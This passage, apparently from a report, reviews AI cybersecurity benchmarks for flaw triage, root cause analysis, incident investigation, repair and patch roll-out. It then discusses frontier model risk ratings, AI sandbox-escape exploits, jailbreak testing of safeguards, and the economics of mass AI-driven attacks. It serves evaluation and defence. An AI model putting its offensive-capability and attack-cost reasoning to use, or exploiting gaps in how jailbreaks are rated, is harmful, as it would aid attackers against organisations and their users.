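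*CWE-bench* (October 2026), which is unrelated to the Java benchmark, comes closest to a real audit. In each of its 250 tasks, the AI gets a project and a description of the system and the threats it faces, and must find and repair the flaws without being told their type, location or number. The designers inserted the flaws into real open-source projects, so they know exactly what they changed. But inserted flaws could be easier or harder to notice than natural ones, and the projects may also contain natural flaws.

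*MobileCybench* (Ho, Boneh and colleagues, 2026) can give credit for flaws that nobody knew about. It uses 495 automatic checks across 13 Android apps to test whether an attacker has broken specific security properties. For example, a check might test whether one user can read another's messages, whatever flaw made that possible. Building and running the benchmark revealed 23 previously unreported vulnerabilities. The method misses violations of any property that its designers didn't think to check, and it doesn't test whether the AI understands the cause of a flaw.

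### Known flaws in borrowed code

Software makers also must handle flaws in code they didn't write. The document reader might use another organisation's image library, and a scanner might warn that this version has a known vulnerability. Scanners often rely on names and version numbers, so they raise an alert even if the document reader never uses the faulty part of the library.

*VEX-BENCH* (Shi, Tsien and colleagues, September 2026) tests whether AI can sort through such alerts. It has 75 cases from 35 projects in Go, Python and Java, with a median of about 273,000 lines of code. The AI receives a project and the public identifier of a vulnerability in one of the project's dependencies, meaning the outside software it uses. The AI can search the web for details. It must decide whether the vulnerability affects the project and, if not, choose one of four reasons: the faulty code is missing,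 the program never reaches it, the project's configuration prevents an attack, or its environment does.

Only 22 of the 75 projects are affected, so an AI that always answered "not affected" would be right 71% of the time. MiniMax-M2.7 did no better. GPT-5.5 was right in 89% of cases and Claude Opus 4.6 in 88%. On average, Opus 4.6 recognised about 19 of the 22 affected projects and GPT-5.5 about 16, but GPT-5.5 raised fewer false alarms. Opus 4.6 would probably be the better choice for a first check, because a missed vulnerability leaves the project open to attack, while a false alarm only takes up some of an analyst's time.

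Accuracy falls to 78% for GPT-5.5 and 76% for Opus 4.6 when the score also counts whether the reason is correct. In 11% to 12% of cases, the model correctly said that the project was unaffected but chose the wrong reason. The reason matters because it affects which precautions the developers should take. For example, if only a configuration setting prevents the attack, they need to know not to change it.

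Shi and colleagues also report an F1 score averaged over the five possible labels, on which GPT-5.5 leads Opus 4.6 by 73.5% to 61.1%. This gap is less impressive than it looks because a few answers can change the average a lot. Three of the labels make up three-fifths of the average but have only 15 cases between them.

Offering a fixed list of reasons is a practical way to test part of an explanation without grading prose, but experts found the labels hard to assign. Five people independently labelled the same 15 cases and reached an agreement score of 0.67, where 0 is the level expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement. They then had to discuss the criteria before labelling the rest.

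### Root cause benchmarks since 2025

In 2025, Guo and colleagues proposed a crowdsourced root cause benchmark that would take its cases from ARVO. ARVO is a collection of nearly 5,000 vulnerabilities from more than 250 C and C++ projects, packaged so that researchers can reproduce each crash.

*From Trace to Line* (Xi, Shao and colleagues, October 2025) introduced T2L-ARVO, a benchmark that partly tests whether AI can find a flaw and its cause in a whole project. It has 50 expert-checked cases from ARVO. An AI agent receives the project, reproduces the crash, examines the evidence and names the lines at fault. With the standard version of the paper's agent, GPT-5 identified 41.7% of the lines that the real fixes had changed. The best version of the agent identified 54.8%.

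These averages don't represent ARVO, because T2L-ARVO has ten cases from each of five crash families. System and runtime errors make up a fifth of the benchmark but only 0.3% of ARVO, and GPT-5 located 10% of the faulty lines in them. Weighting GPT-5's score for each family by that family's share of ARVO gives 47%, compared with a simple average of 39%.

T2L-ARVO also doesn't score explanations, so an AI that named line 43 of the document reader for the wrong reason would pass. VulnGym includes a written cause for each of its flaws, but its scores use only the locations and the paths between them.

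Other work from 2026 does examine the reasons behind an AI's answer. *Beyond True or False* (2026) counts an answer as successful only if both the verdict and the reasoning match those of experts, but it uses short pieces of code. *DREA* (2026) uses a language model to check whether an AI has correctly identified the root cause, and calls a right verdict with a wrong explanation a "Lucky Hit", but its benchmark tells the AI which function and file to examine. *KernelDiag* (2026) comes closer to what Guo and colleagues wanted, although it is a tool rather than a benchmark. It diagnoses crashes across the Linux kernel, and both people and language models rated its explanations.

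The gap that Guo and colleagues identified is therefore only partly closed. As of December 2026, none of these benchmarks gives an AI a whole project without the flaw's location and then scores its written explanation of the cause against an expert's. The lack of written explanations still hampers research. *Mixed-Initiative Mining of Root-Cause Analyses into Audit Priors for C/C++ Vulnerability Hunting* (November 2026) relied on a dataset that had fixes and triggering inputs but no written explanations of the causes, so it used a language model to write them from the code, the crash and a debugger.

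It is also hard to count the flaws an AI has found when their causes are poorly understood. *FuzzingBrain-Bench V1* (2026) identifies each crash by its type and up to three function names. If one missing check causes crashes in three functions, the benchmark may count three discoveries. This is a sensible compromise for automatic scoring, but the total measures distinct crashes rather than flaws.

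### Deciding which cause is correct

The easiest reference answer to obtain is the set of lines that developers changed to fix the flaw, since anyone can extract it automatically and get the same result. But developers often tidy up other code in the same change. In VLoc Bench, the median fix changes three files and about 15% of fixes change ten or more, and these files may not all contain the flaw. A fix may also treat only the symptom. If the flaw is a missing check, the old version has no line for it, so the evaluator has to choose a nearby line to represent it.

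The choice of measure also affects the results. Suppose the fix for the document reader changes lines 42, 43 and 44. One AI lists line 43 first, then lines 310 and 311. Another lists line 310 first, then lines 42, 43 and 44.

| Lines listed, in order | Top-1 hit | Precision | Recall | Line-level F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 43, 310, 311 | Yes | 1/3 | 1/3 | 0.33 |
| 310, 42, 43, 44 | No | 3/4 | 3/3 | 0.86 |

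A top-1 hit means that the first line on the list is correct. The AI that listed line 43 first scores higher on this measure but much lower on F1. *Beyond Refusal* (2026) reported a similar result for a model and a version of it altered to stop refusing requests. The original was slightly better at putting a correct line first, but the altered version had a higher average F1. Top-1 is more useful for a developer who will look at only one place, and F1 for one who wants every line that may need changing. Neither measure would detect a wrong explanation.

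Experts can write explanations that cover what line numbers leave out, such as why the length in the document reader needed checking, but this is slow. Shi and colleagues' annotators took about half an hour per case just to choose from a short list of labels. At that speed, having two people examine every vulnerability in ARVO would take about 5,000 hours, and writing full explanations would take longer. Experts may also disagree about whether to blame `read_header` or `draw_row`. A good benchmark would accept both explanations if a fix based on either would work.

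The evaluator can also ask the AI to repair the flaw, then test the repair with inputs the AI hasn't seen. Suppose the AI limits the length in `draw_row`, and the original invoice no longer crashes the program. If the print preview uses the same unchecked length in another function, a second file could still crash it. A check in `read_header` would stop both files. Testing with the second file helps the evaluator tell whether the AI repaired the cause or only a symptom, as long as the evaluator can find inputs that reach the flaw by different routes.

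This test can misjudge how well an AI understands the flaw. An AI could pass by making the document reader reject every document with an image, so the evaluator also has to check that ordinary documents still open. It could also pass by adding limits to both functions without understanding where the false length came from. And an AI that diagnoses the flaw correctly may still fail because it writes a faulty repair.

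A language model can judge thousands of written explanations cheaply if it has a reliable account of the real cause to compare them with. *DREA*'s judge uses the public record of the vulnerability and its fix to check the type of flaw, the code involved, the root cause and how an attacker could exploit it. The deliberately strict rules prevent vague answers from passing, but an AI that describes a different plausible flaw also fails, even if that flaw is real.

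A judge may also too readily accept a confident explanation that names the right function. *Correct Verdicts, Flawed Reasoning* (2026) makes explanations easier to check by requiring the AI to describe a flaw as a sequence of changes in the program's state. For example, the program reserves memory, releases it and then uses it again. Software can then check each step against the code. This works best for flaws that fit a known sequence, and less well for mistakes in a program's business rules.

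Evaluators who use a language model as a judge should test it with answers that are wrong in known ways. The second answer in the document reader example would be a good test because it names line 43 but gives a false reason. A judge that accepts it is probably scoring only the flaw's location, not the explanation of its cause.

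## Testing incident investigation, repair and the roll-out of fixes

After a successful attack, defenders have to work out how it happened, fix the flaw that allowed it and install the fix on every affected machine. Working out how it happened, for example by tracing an alarm on the surveyors' file server back to the fake invoice, is also root cause analysis, but the evidence is in logs rather than source code.

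### Reconstructing an attack from logs

*ExCyTIn-Bench* (Wu, Velazco and colleagues, 2025) tests this kind of investigation fairly directly. It provides 57 tables of logs from eight simulated attacks on a fictional company in Microsoft's cloud. Each attack is based on a real one. The AI has to learn how the tables are organised and search them with database queries.

The questions come from a graph that links each security alert to the accounts, files, addresses and other items it mentions. Each question gives the AI one alert with some of its details and asks for an item connected to a different alert. At the surveyors', the AI might start from the login to the file server and have to name the file that infected the laptop. A language model wrote 7,542 questions, and the main test uses 589.

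A correct answer earns 1 point. A wrong answer earns 0.4 if it includes the finding one step before the answer, 0.16 for the finding before that, and so on. Claude Opus 4.5 had the highest average score, 0.606, followed by GPT-5.1 with 0.582. These averages include partial credit, so the share of questions each model answered correctly could be lower. Both models came out in late 2025, so current models would probably do better.

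The alerts help the AI a lot. When Wu and colleagues removed the alert tables, GPT-4o's average score fell from 0.26 to 0.21. When they kept only the alerts, it rose to 0.46. GPT-4o did best when it only had to connect events that other security software had already flagged. Because every question comes from the alerts, the benchmark can't test whether an AI would find a step that triggered no alert, such as an intruder quietly copying the client files.

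Each question also reveals what to look for, whereas a real analyst has to decide what to ask. In a harder version, the AI would be given the first alert, asked to reconstruct the whole sequence of events, and scored on how many steps it found, missed and invented.

Repeated attempts can inflate the scores. With the same prompt, GPT-4o's average rose from 0.35 to 0.56 when it could try each question up to three times. But the harness triggered retries based on the score, which an analyst at work couldn't do because they have no answer key.

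### Malware logs and threat reports

*CyberSOCEval* (Deason, Bali and colleagues, 2025) tests narrower skills with multiple-choice questions. In one part, the AI answers 609 questions about logs of what malicious programs did on an isolated machine. Models got between 23% and 34% of these right. In the other part, the AI answers 588 questions about published reports on attackers and their methods. Scores ranged from 43% to 53% when the models received the reports as images, and were 5 to 10 points higher when they received the text.

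An answer counts only if the AI selects every correct option and no wrong ones. The models clearly did better than random guessing, which would score about 0.6% on the malware questions and 1.7% on the reports. But a model that picks three of the four correct options gets the same score as one that picks none.

Deason and colleagues, who work at Meta and the security company CrowdStrike, used multiple-choice questions to make the results easy to repeat. They accept that this format doesn't test whether an AI can decide when to act. They left incident response for later work, partly because the right order for dealing with threats depends on the business and on the analyst's judgement. Their results predate GPT-5 and Claude 4, so they are weak evidence about current models.

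### Recognising command and control traffic

The main results of these two benchmarks don't show whether an AI can recognise an attacker's command and control (C2) traffic. ExCyTIn-Bench labels one of its eight attacks "Covert C2", but only 11 of its 589 questions come from that attack. The label describes the attack rather than the individual questions, so an AI could score well on them by finding an account or a file. CyberSOCEval's logs include network connections, and one of its sample questions is about how to check whether a given address belongs to C2 infrastructure. The AI doesn't have to notice the suspicious connection, so that question tests knowledge of a method.

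A direct test would mix C2 connections with harmless ones that resemble them. In the surveyors example, the intruder's program is disguised as printer software, so the logs should also contain a real printer program checking for updates. The AI would list the connections it considers malicious, and the evaluator would report precision and recall, as in the tests of flaw detection.

### Failures without an attacker

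*OpenRCA* (Xu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) has far more data, but it covers ordinary breakdowns. It contains 335 failures from a telecom database, a bank and an online market, along with 68 GB of logs, performance measurements and records of requests. The AI receives a 30-minute period and must identify the component that failed, the time, the reason, or some combination of these. It chooses components and reasons from supplied lists and earns a point only if every answer is right. The best system solved 11.34% of the cases.

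According to *How Far Can Root Cause Analysis Go on Real-World Telemetry Data?* (Gopal and Krishnan, 2026), the strongest results published by July 2026 were 34% of cases solved for the market, 40% for the bank and 47% for the telecom system. Together, that is about 130 of the 335 cases. But the system had a knowledge base about handling faults, and without it, it solves only about 40 cases.

Gopal and Krishnan saw a similar effect. They derived rules from failures in one installation of the online market, using the known answers, and applied them to a second installation. The share of cases solved rose from 14.1% to 35.9%. The two installations have the same layout and kinds of fault, so the rules might not help at another company. But a company's own analysts would have this sort of local knowledge, so a test without it may underrate an AI that works alongside them.

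OpenRCA is weak evidence of how well a model can investigate intrusions, because intruders can delete logs or imitate normal activity, unlike ordinary faults such as a failing disk. OpenRCA also leaves out failures whose causes engineers couldn't confirm from the data, which helped reduce the set from 412 to 335. After a real break-in, the evidence may be missing, and the right answer may be that nobody can tell how the intruder got in. A good benchmark would include some cases like that and give credit for that answer.

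A single score for the final answer is also hard to interpret. *EviRCA* (2026) points out that low scores may reflect trouble with spotting anomalies or writing code rather than with reasoning about the cause. High scores can mislead too. *DataTrace* (2026) reports that the successor to OpenRCA also scores the steps between cause and symptom, and that a large share of correct answers had no proper grounding in the evidence.

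| Benchmark | Evidence | Questions or cases | Credit | Best result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ExCyTIn-Bench | Logs from eight simulated attacks | 589 | Partial | 0.606 average |
| CyberSOCEval, malware | Logs of malicious programs | 609 | All or nothing | About 34% |
| CyberSOCEval, reports | 45 published reports, as images | 588 | All or nothing | About 53% |
| OpenRCA | Data from three working systems | 335 | All or nothing | 34% to 47%, depending on the system |

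### Why a fix needs two kinds of test

Once analysts know which flaw the attacker used, someone has to repair it. An attack test checks that the attack no longer works, and a functional test catches repairs that break the program, such as one that makes the document reader reject every document with an image.

SEC-bench, a benchmark of security repairs, uses only attack tests. *Towards Demystifying and Repairing LLM-in-the-Loop Vulnerabilities* (Ma, Rong and colleagues, 2026) reports that it has 200 flaws from 29 projects, with one attack test for each, and quotes a score of 26.2% for SWE-agent with GPT-4o. Some of the repairs that passed may have broken the program, and GPT-4o is from 2024, so the score is a poor guide to how many usable fixes a current AI could produce.

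Ma and colleagues used both kinds of test on software built around language models. In 41 of the flaws they tested, the attack works through the model itself, for example by getting it to write a harmful database command that the application then runs. Another 75 flaws come from similar software but don't depend on the model's behaviour. The 116 flaws have 429 attack tests and 411 functional tests in total. The attack tests replay fixed malicious outputs instead of calling a live model, which keeps the results stable but skips the step of manipulating the model.

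They paired five repair agents with four models. On average, the 20 combinations repaired 25.8% of the flaws that work through a model and 36.6% of the others. The gap nearly disappears for the best combination, OpenHands with GPT-5.2-Codex, which repaired 22 of the 41 flaws in the first group (54%) and 42 of the 75 in the second (56%). The developers' own fixes were also larger for the first group, changing a median of 43 lines, compared with 14 for the second.

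Most of the failed patches satisfied one kind of test but not the other. In 219 attempts, the agent kept the program working but left the hole open. In 120, it closed the hole but broke something else. From these counts, it is possible to work out how the agents would have scored under weaker tests:

| What a patch must pass | Successful attempts |
|---|---|
| Attack tests and functional tests | 201 of 772 (26%) |
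| Attack tests only | 321 of 772 (42%) |
| Functional tests only | 420 of 772 (54%) |

Using functional tests alone would have more than doubled the score. Ma and colleagues also say that 72.3% of generated patches pass only one kind of test, but that figure is the share of failed patches only (339 of 469).

One failure involved LlamaIndex, a toolkit for connecting language models to data. An attacker could get the model to write a database command that created files on the server. The agent's fix blocked a list of dangerous words, which also stopped harmless queries containing a word such as "attach". The developers instead configured the database to block the dangerous action, however the query was worded.

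In a chat application, the agent made one part of the program clean up unsafe web content before displaying it. This blocked three versions of the attack, but a fourth avoided the cleanup by taking a different path through the code. With only one attack test, the repair would probably have passed. Ma and colleagues kept only versions of an attack that worked before the developers' own repair and failed after it.

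### The AI Cyber Challenge

Repair benchmarks usually tell the AI about the flaw. DARPA, the American military's research agency, instead ran the AI Cyber Challenge to see whether AI systems could find and repair flaws in real software without human help. Guo and colleagues mention one early success, a repair to an error in the widely used database SQLite.

DARPA announced the results of the final in August 2025. The seven finalists' systems found 54 of the planted flaws and patched 43 of them. They also found 18 flaws that nobody had planted, and supplied patches for 11. These totals show that AI could by then find some flaws and write working patches for them, though they combine the work of seven systems and don't measure what any one could do. A benchmark that supplies the flaw can't show this, because it doesn't test whether AI can find the flaw in the first place.

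In *SoK: Measuring What Matters for Closed-Loop Security Agents*, Khurana and Jain (2025) call the challenge a step in the right direction because it joins the two stages, but they object that a final score doesn't show where a system is weak. A system that patches few flaws may have failed to find the others, misunderstood them or written bad repairs. Recording the result of each stage for each flaw would show which of these happened.

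### Getting the fix onto every machine

A patch protects a system only once it is installed. In 2025, Guo and colleagues found no benchmark for patch deployment and no research on using AI for it. The repair tests described here don't fill this gap, because they all end with a patched program in a test environment.

*Dynamic Cyber Ranges* comes closer to testing deployment because its AI defenders changed settings on running networks, but they did this to stop an intruder, not to install a software update. A deployment test would need to catch mistakes like theirs, such as making every server unreachable.

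Suppose the maker of the document reader releases a fix and the surveyors ask an AI to install it on thirty laptops. Two laptops are switched off, one runs an older version, and four have a map-reading add-on that the update breaks. The AI would have to find every copy of the reader, try the update on a few machines first, deal with the add-on, and update the switched-off laptops later.

The evaluator would then rerun the attack on each laptop and check that the staff could still open their documents. Checking the version number isn't enough, because a program may keep running its old code until someone restarts it. The score should also include how long the staff couldn't work and whether the AI could undo a bad update. The evaluator could test the latter by supplying a faulty update and counting how many laptops received it before the AI stopped the roll-out.

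An average alone doesn't show how well the AI rolled out a fix. If the AI updates 27 laptops after one day and the other three after 20 days, the laptops spend a total of 87 days unprotected. If it updates all thirty after three days, the total is 90. The first roll-out has a slightly lower total, but it gives an attacker 20 days to find one of the three remaining laptops, and the fake invoice attack needed only one. A benchmark should report when the last machine received the fix as well as the total. It should also report exposed systems separately, since the NCSC wants organisations to fix those within hours.

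### Following one flaw all the way through

Khurana and Jain reviewed 21 works on AI agents and benchmarks, published up to August 2025, and found that researchers mostly tested each stage in isolation. Real security work often goes wrong in the handoffs between stages. An agent that receives a perfect description of a flaw isn't tested on handling mistakes from the stage before. Benchmarks also usually reset after each task, so an agent can't use what it learned from one flaw when it meets the next.

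One proposed benchmark would link reconnaissance, exploitation, root cause analysis, repair and validation, with a separate check at each stage and limits on time and cost. Its scale for root cause analysis has five levels. An AI reaches the first by describing the symptom, the third by identifying the exact line or setting at fault, and the fifth by explaining the broader weakness behind the mistake. The scale would give credit for explanations that most tests of code flaws ignore. The validation scale ranges from checking that the program still starts to testing other versions of the same flaw.

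Their proposed overall score is less convincing. It multiplies a measure of results by a measure of efficiency. The results half is a weighted sum:

results = w₁ × completion + w₂ × correctness + w₃ × speed

Completion is the share of flaws for which the AI produces a patch that passes the tests. Correctness is the share of those patches that a stricter check confirms are right. Suppose there are 100 flaws, and completion, correctness and speed have equal weight. One AI patches 10 flaws, all correctly, while another patches 60 and gets 24 right. If they are equally fast, the first scores higher (0.10 + 1.00 against 0.60 + 0.40), although it repaired fewer than half as many flaws. Some defenders might still prefer the first AI, because the second leaves 36 flaws that people wrongly believe are fixed. Reporting the numbers of real and false repairs separately would be clearer.

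The efficiency half of the score penalizes an agent for using more elaborate planning, memory or tools than the task needs. Under one suggested setting, planning one level above what is needed halves that part of the score. A defender has little reason to care how elaborate a plan was if it worked and cost little. Money and time matter more to defenders and are easier to measure.

Even this proposal stops at a validated patch, before deployment. Among existing tests, the AI Cyber Challenge and CWE-bench both combine finding a flaw with repairing it, but neither tests deploying the fix on working machines. None of the tests discussed here follows a single flaw from discovery through diagnosis and repair to deployment of the fix.

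Different organisations do different parts of the work, which is part of the difficulty. The surveyors would investigate the break-in, the maker of the document reader would repair the flaw, and the surveyors would then install the update. A realistic test could use a separate AI agent for each organisation and let the agents exchange only what the real organisations would share. If the surveyors' agent reported a crash but left out the invoice, the maker's agent might repair the wrong function.

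An evaluator could measure the damage from such mistakes by running each case twice. In the first run, each stage would start from the AI's own output from the previous stage. In the second, the evaluator would replace that output with a correct version. If the AI did well only in the second run, tests of the separate stages would have overstated how much of the work it could do unaided.

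## What missing stages do to an estimate of cyber risk

AI developers use test scores to decide how to release a model. A developer first defines a threshold, which is a level of ability it considers dangerous. It then tests whether a new model has reached that threshold, and takes stricter precautions if the model has. When the tests leave out part of an attack, the developer may choose precautions that are too weak or too strict.

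### OpenAI's two thresholds

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) deals with severe harm, which the company defines as death or grave injury for thousands of people, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. It sets two thresholds for cybersecurity, and a model can meet each in two ways.

| Threshold | Route through exploitation | Route through whole attacks | What OpenAI must do |
|---|---|---|---|
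| High | The model automates finding and exploiting useful vulnerabilities | The model automates whole operations against reasonably hardened targets | Have safeguards against misuse before release |
| Critical | Without human help, the model finds and exploits unknown flaws of every severity in many hardened critical systems | Given only a goal, the model plans and carries out new kinds of attack on hardened targets | Halt development until it has specified strong enough safeguards |

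Either route is enough for a Critical rating, so OpenAI can give one for exploitation alone, even if nobody has tested whether the model can hide or keep control of a machine. Ruling out a threshold is harder because the evaluator has to show that the model fails on both routes, and the second route requires tests of whole attacks.

In July 2026, OpenAI rated GPT-5.6 Sol High but not Critical. To rule out Critical, OpenAI added a test of whether the model could find and exploit flaws in widely used, hardened software. The model produced no working exploit of critical severity for any of that software in its standard configuration. This is good evidence about exploitation but not about whole attacks. OpenAI's table of cyber evaluations for the model also lacked a cyber range, although its evaluation of GPT-5.4 Thinking in March had included one.

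Better evidence about whole attacks came later. GPT-5.6 Sol solved 6 of Irregular's 10 CyScenarioBench challenges at least once, but failed on AISI's Zero Energy range. The extra test alone could not have established the July rating, though the rating may well have been right.

### The evidence on GPT-6 Astra

On 7 August 2026, OpenAI announced that it could not rule out a Critical rating for GPT-6 Astra, which was still in development. OpenAI also paused one kind of training on its latest models for two weeks, according to its *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026). The pause followed the early results on Astra and a security incident at Hugging Face, which hosts AI models. OpenAI confirmed the Critical rating on 1 September and released the model two days later.

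OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) sets out the evidence. The table shows the main results that it gives as figures or clear outcomes.

| Test | Result | What it tests |
|---|---|---|
| ExploitBench | 100% | Exploiting known flaws in the V8 JavaScript engine |
| SRE-Bench | 99.2% within four attempts | Working out what a program does without its source code |
| Sandbox Bench | 10 of 22 | Exploiting flaws in software like that inside OpenAI's systems |
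| Supervised tests by OpenAI's experts | Working exploits for a browser and an operating system | Finding and exploiting unknown flaws |
| FrontierCyber, run by Irregular | 86 of 226 | Finding and exploiting flaws in real software and hardware |
| CyScenarioBench, run by Irregular | 9 of 10 at least once, 59% on average | Long attacks with many steps |
| Atomic Challenges, run by Irregular | 20 of 22 | Single skills, including network attacks and evasion |

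Most of this evidence is about finding and exploiting flaws. None of the results measures persistence or command and control (C2) separately, though the long attacks in CyScenarioBench may involve both. OpenAI does consider persistence when it imagines possible catastrophes, asking for each one whether Astra would make it easier to sustain an intrusion.

The supervised tests are the most convincing. OpenAI's experts gave Astra a goal, the target's source code and standard tools, but could not suggest ideas. After 29 hours, Astra had an exploit chain that escaped the sandbox of a browser version without some of the usual protections. It needed another 12 hours to adapt the chain to the official release. This is strong evidence that Astra can chain exploits, one of the abilities that Zhuo and colleagues said benchmarks left out.

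The operating system test is less clear evidence of chaining. On 1 September, OpenAI wrote that Astra had combined several flaws to gain full control. In the system card two days later, it wrote that Astra found several flaws but used one of them in the finished exploit.

Two hardened targets are also few for a threshold that refers to "many", and Irregular saw no successful attack on a fully hardened target. OpenAI was probably right to choose the higher rating anyway, because a model that can break into a current browser unaided is dangerous even if it can't break into many other systems. The strongest public evidence on the whole-attack route, Astra's success on Zero Energy, appeared three months after the release.

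The focus on exploitation also affects how OpenAI tests its safeguards. Four outside companies looked for jailbreaks, which are prompts that get round a model's restrictions. OpenAI first checks whether a jailbreak produces help that its policies forbid. For cybersecurity, it then uses ExploitBench to measure how much of its ability the model keeps when jailbroken, and the result informs the jailbreak's severity rating. A jailbreak that helped an intruder stay hidden in a company's network, but was little use for attacking a JavaScript engine, might therefore get too low a rating.

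### What each stage costs an attacker

Google DeepMind's *A Framework for Evaluating Emerging Cyberattack Capabilities of AI* starts from the attacker's costs. Its researchers analysed more than 12,000 attempts to use AI in cyberattacks, which Google's threat intelligence staff had collected from over 20 countries. From these and other incident records, they chose seven representative attack chains:

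- phishing
- malware
- denial of service, which overwhelms a system with traffic
- man-in-the-middle attacks, which intercept communications
- SQL injection, which slips commands into a website's database
- zero-day attacks
- cross-site scripting, which plants malicious code in a web page

The researchers then looked for the costly stages in each chain, because an AI that makes an expensive stage cheap changes what attackers can afford. As a check, ten of Google's offensive security experts estimated the cost of repeating 13 major attacks, including the Equifax break-in, without AI. They estimated the working days and expenses for each stage, assuming an attacker as skilled as a typical Google security expert. A stage was a bottleneck if it made up at least 10% of the total cost.

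| Kill chain stage | Attacks in which it was a bottleneck | Average share of cost |
|---|---|---|
| Weaponization | 9 | 35.9% |
| Reconnaissance | 7 | 19.2% |
| Actions on objectives | 5 | 17.6% |
| Exploitation | 4 | 9.8% |
| Delivery | 4 | 8.3% |
| Command and control | 3 | 6.4% |
| Installation | 2 | 3.2% |

Installation and C2 together cost about as much as exploitation, which benchmarks test far more often. But exploitation benchmarks cover more than exploitation's 9.8% share of the cost. Writing an exploit is part of weaponization, the most expensive stage of the kill chain, so a test such as ExploitGym covers some of that stage too.

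These shares are rough because only one or two experts made the initial estimates for each attack, and a single case can change an average a lot. Actions on objectives cost an average of $525,000 with the SolarWinds espionage campaign included and $16,500 without it.

The researchers also tested an experimental version of Gemini 2.0 Flash on 50 unpublished challenges, and it solved 11. It solved 40% of the challenges on operational security, which includes avoiding detection, but only 6.25% of those on exploiting vulnerabilities. They concluded that evaluations focus on exploitation and neglect evasion and persistence, where AI already showed considerable potential.

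The finding about neglect agrees with the audits of benchmark coverage from the same year. The finding about potential is weaker. The researchers suggest the operational security tasks may have been easier because they needed fewer long sequences of exact commands. Also, only one of their two descriptions of the category mentions persistence, so it's unclear how much persistence the model had to achieve.

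The balance between skills has since changed. In Irregular's tests, GPT-6 Astra was much better at exploitation than at evasion. The two sets of tests aren't directly comparable, but the contrast is a good reason to retest every stage with each generation of models.

### A saving of 18% or 58%

Suppose an attack takes 100 hours of work, of which exploitation takes 20. An AI that cuts exploitation by 90% saves 18 hours, or 18% of the total. If it also halves the other 80 hours, it saves another 40, and the total saving is 58%. In general, if stage *i* takes a share *sᵢ* of the work and AI cuts it by a fraction *rᵢ*, then

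total saving = s₁r₁ + s₂r₂ + … + sₙrₙ

| | Exploitation | Everything else | Total | Attacks possible in 1,000 hours |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No AI | 20 hours | 80 hours | 100 hours | 10 |
| AI helps only with exploitation | 2 hours | 80 hours | 82 hours | About 12 |
| AI helps with everything | 2 hours | 40 hours | 42 hours | About 24 |

A benchmark that tests only exploitation would give both AIs the same score, even though one lets the attacker carry out about twice as many attacks as the other.

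An evaluator who has tested only exploitation can still give a range for the time saved. If AI doesn't help with the other 80 hours, the saving is 18%. If it cuts those by 90% too, the saving is 90%. Testing the longest missing stage narrows the range most. For example, if a new test covered 40 of the 80 hours and showed no saving, the upper limit would fall from 90% to 54%.

Turning benchmark scores into savings is harder than the formula suggests, because a success rate of 40% doesn't mean a saving of 40%. Suppose a task takes ten hours by hand and checking the AI's attempt takes one. The attacker always spends the hour checking and, 60% of the time, has to do the task by hand as well. The average is seven hours, a saving of 30%. If checking took four hours, the AI would save nothing. The Google DeepMind researchers proposed a score for the change in an attacker's costs, but they reported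 Gemini's results as success rates.

Hours are also the wrong measure for an attacker who lacks a skill. If nobody in a criminal group can write an exploit and the group can't afford to buy one, an AI that writes exploits makes a new attack possible. The Google survey can't show this effect because it assumes the attacker is already an expert.

### False reassurance and false alarm

A low exploitation score is falsely reassuring when AI is already good at the stages nobody tested. Suppose a model is very bad at writing exploits, but the surveyors' intruder already has one for the out-of-date document reader. The model could still study the firm's website, write a convincing email to the bookkeeper, look through the laptop and find the saved password. An evaluator who saw only the exploitation score would conclude that the model couldn't help this intruder.

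The opposite error, a false alarm, happens when the real obstacle is a stage that nobody tested. In December 2025, OpenAI announced that it was planning as though each new model could reach the level of cybersecurity risk it calls High. Axios' *New OpenAI models likely pose "high" cybersecurity risk, company says* (2025) reports the capture-the-flag scores that accompanied the announcement, which rose from 27% for GPT-5 in August to 76% for GPT-5.1-Codex-Max in November. OpenAI said a High model might, for instance, give meaningful help with complex, stealthy intrusions into companies. Capture-the-flag tasks provide very little evidence about stealth when nobody is watching for the intruder.

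OpenAI's *GPT-5.3-Codex System Card* (February 2026) reports that GPT-5.3-Codex was the first model the company treated as High in cybersecurity. Irregular's *Model Evaluation* found that the model performed strongly on single tasks but did worse when a task required long coordination or well-timed decisions. It completed none of the CyScenarioBench scenarios, so it would have been wrong to take "High" to mean that the model could carry out a whole attack.

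The rating is still defensible, because a model can reach High through exploitation alone, and Irregular described the rating as a precaution that early warning signs can trigger. The caution was also useful preparation, since GPT-6 Astra solved nine of the ten CyScenarioBench challenges seven months later.

Overestimating a model's cyber risk can lead to unnecessary restrictions and monitoring. OpenAI warned that Astra's safeguards would sometimes interrupt legitimate work, including defensive security work, and estimated that monitoring its most capable models during development added about 20% to the computing used by the monitored activity. But a developer can relax safeguards that turn out to be too strict. Underestimating the risk is much harder to correct if the developer has published the model for anyone to download, because it can't take the copies back.

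### Filling a missing stage by hand

Some people object that it hardly matters if AI can't do a stage, because a person or an existing tool can do it instead. This is convincing for a well-funded attacker with one important target. The Google experts put the average cost of C2 at $17,300 and of installation at $8,300, which a government could easily afford. Such an attacker could also use ready-made C2 software.

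The objection is much weaker for attacks on many targets. Suppose an AI attacks 10,000 small firms and gets a foothold in 2% of them. If a person has to spend three hours on each of the 200 footholds, finishing the attacks takes 600 hours, or 15 working weeks. If AI cuts this to 15 minutes each, finishing them takes 50 hours. In this case, the missing stage limits how many attacks one criminal can complete, although it doesn't prevent any particular one.

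An evaluator should therefore specify the kind of attacker when estimating risk. For a group of experts, the most informative tests cover skills that few experts have, such as finding new flaws in hardened software. For one person with little training, an AI's failure at any stage could stop the attack, unless that person can buy a tool or hire someone to complete that stage.

### When low success rates pay

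Zhuo and colleagues argue that AI can be dangerous without being good at hacking. They imagine a criminal who wants money, lacks a government's resources, and is limited mainly by how many hours people can work. This criminal cares only about total profit, not about which firms get robbed. If each attempt is cheap enough, a few successes can pay for a very large number of failures.

Zhuo and colleagues don't calculate how low the success rate could go before attacks stop making money. If an attempt costs *c* and a successful attack brings in *v*, the attacks make money when the success rate is above *c/v*. Suppose robbing a small firm brings in $2,000. A criminal who pays someone $400 for a day's work on each attempt needs to succeed more than 20% of the time. At $168 per attempt, the median cost of a GPT-6.2 Astra run on Zero Energy, the break-even rate falls to 8.4%. At $1.19, AISI's estimate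 for a long DeepSeek V4-Pro run, it falls to about 0.06%.

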